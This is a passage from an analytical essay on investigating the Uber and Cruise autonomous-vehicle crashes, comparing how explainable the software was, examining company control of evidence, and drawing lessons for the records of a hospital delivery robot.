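The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Whenever it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

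If the software had predicted her path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped in time, provided that the brakes responded with little delay. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact at that moment. In normal operation, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and build up to that at 5 metres per second cubed. At these limits, stopping from 19.9 metres per second takes about 42 metres.

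The records therefore show three separate faults: unstable classification, discarded positions and delayed braking. Uber fixed the last two directly by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions and by removing the delay. The records do not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

With an end-to-end network, investigators would have had only the sensor data and the times and speeds in this table. The car slowed slightly between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact because it was planning to turn right, but an investigator could easily have concluded from the speeds that it was reacting to the woman. Investigators would have had to replay the recording without the woman, then with her but without the bicycle, and then with her at a crosswalk. This might have shown which feature of the scene mattered, but engineers would have had no rule about earlier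 positions to correct, so they would have had to retrain the network and test it again.

Uber carried out one replay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging for the new version, but it is weak evidence about the cause of the crash because the version contained other changes too. Restoring only the earlier positions would have isolated their effect.

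The software also explains only part of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

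Exponent examined the outputs of the perception, prediction and planning software frame by frame. The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before it hit her.

The most useful finding was why the software chose to pull over after the collision instead of making an emergency stop. The collision software looked up where the pedestrian had been just before the impact. The car's body hid most of her from the laser sensors, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which its rules required pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in the map prevented the software from treating this as a place to stop.

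The records also let Exponent rule out misclassification as a cause of the dragging. The software had repeatedly failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, but the rules treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. An investigator with only the video might well have blamed the classification, and a repair based on that diagnosis would have left the danger in place.

Readable outputs did not explain everything here either. Cruise's prediction software was a deep-learning network. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because this network predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The records show the prediction but not what in the scene produced it.

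Experts can also disagree about the same data. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. He also criticises the analysis for comparing the car sometimes with a human driver and sometimes with an immature robot, and better records would not settle which comparison is right.

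If an end-to-end network had driven the car, the log would have shown that it stopped and moved off again a twentieth of a second later, but investigators would have found no entry reading "side impact" and no map error. The network might not have detected the woman, or it might have learned to clear the road after any bump. Investigators could have altered the images and replayed them, but scenes with a person under the car are probably so rare in training data that the network's responses to the edited versions would be hard to interpret.

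A network that also outputs readable objects, as Waymo's does, would give investigators more evidence, but they would still have to test whether the action depended on those outputs.

Cruise recalled its software to change how the cars behaved after a collision. The defect was in the collision detection subsystem, according to NHTSA. The delivery robot's maker can prevent a similar accident without explaining the robot's network. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. Likewise, a simple rule could keep the delivery robot still after any contact until a member of staff has looked underneath it. The safety case should include this rule and a test with a dummy on the floor, where the laser scanner may not detect it.

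### Who controls the evidence

Both investigations relied heavily on the companies they were investigating. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and a playback, and managers from Uber and Volvo belonged to the group that studied the car's automation. Investigators need this help because only the company's engineers may know what an entry in the data means, but it also gives the company a chance to influence the result. The NTSB could at least ask its own questions and publish its own conclusions.

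In San Francisco, the police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Exponent later stated that it relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete. Cruise redacted many passages of Exponent's analysis before publishing it. Koopman found no mention of a systematic effort to preserve evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. He recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

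The investigation also could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening (Fortune, 2024). Quinn Emanuel learned only after Cruise's mass redundancies that two remote operators had seen relevant events. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The law firm also represented Cruise's owner, General Motors, and Smith (2024) observes that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

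Authorities may not ask for data before an accident. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the fatal crash. Arizona's transport and public safety departments had not collected safety information from companies testing self-driving cars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

An injured person is in a weaker position than any agency. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a claimant needs the underlying data and an expert to interpret them. Buiten and colleagues suggest that courts could more readily treat a product as defective if the producer could reasonably have built a more explainable one. That would give producers a reason to keep readable outputs and good logs.

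The hospital could have the same difficulty. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain an AI decision often lacks the evidence, because suppliers hold parts of it and logs often omit the model version. The delivery robot's maker may buy its VLA from one company and rent computing from another.

The hospital should therefore settle access to the records and the network in the purchase contract. After an injury, it keeps the robot on site and stops the recorder from overwriting anything. An independent body holds the weights of every version and the software to run them, and the contract binds the VLA's supplier to this too. Investigators may run and alter the network themselves but must keep the maker's trade secrets confidential. Once a year, the hospital picks a recording of routine operation and asks the independent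 body to reproduce the robot's action from it. If the replay gives a different speed from the one recorded, the hospital learns that its records are inadequate before it needs them for an investigation.
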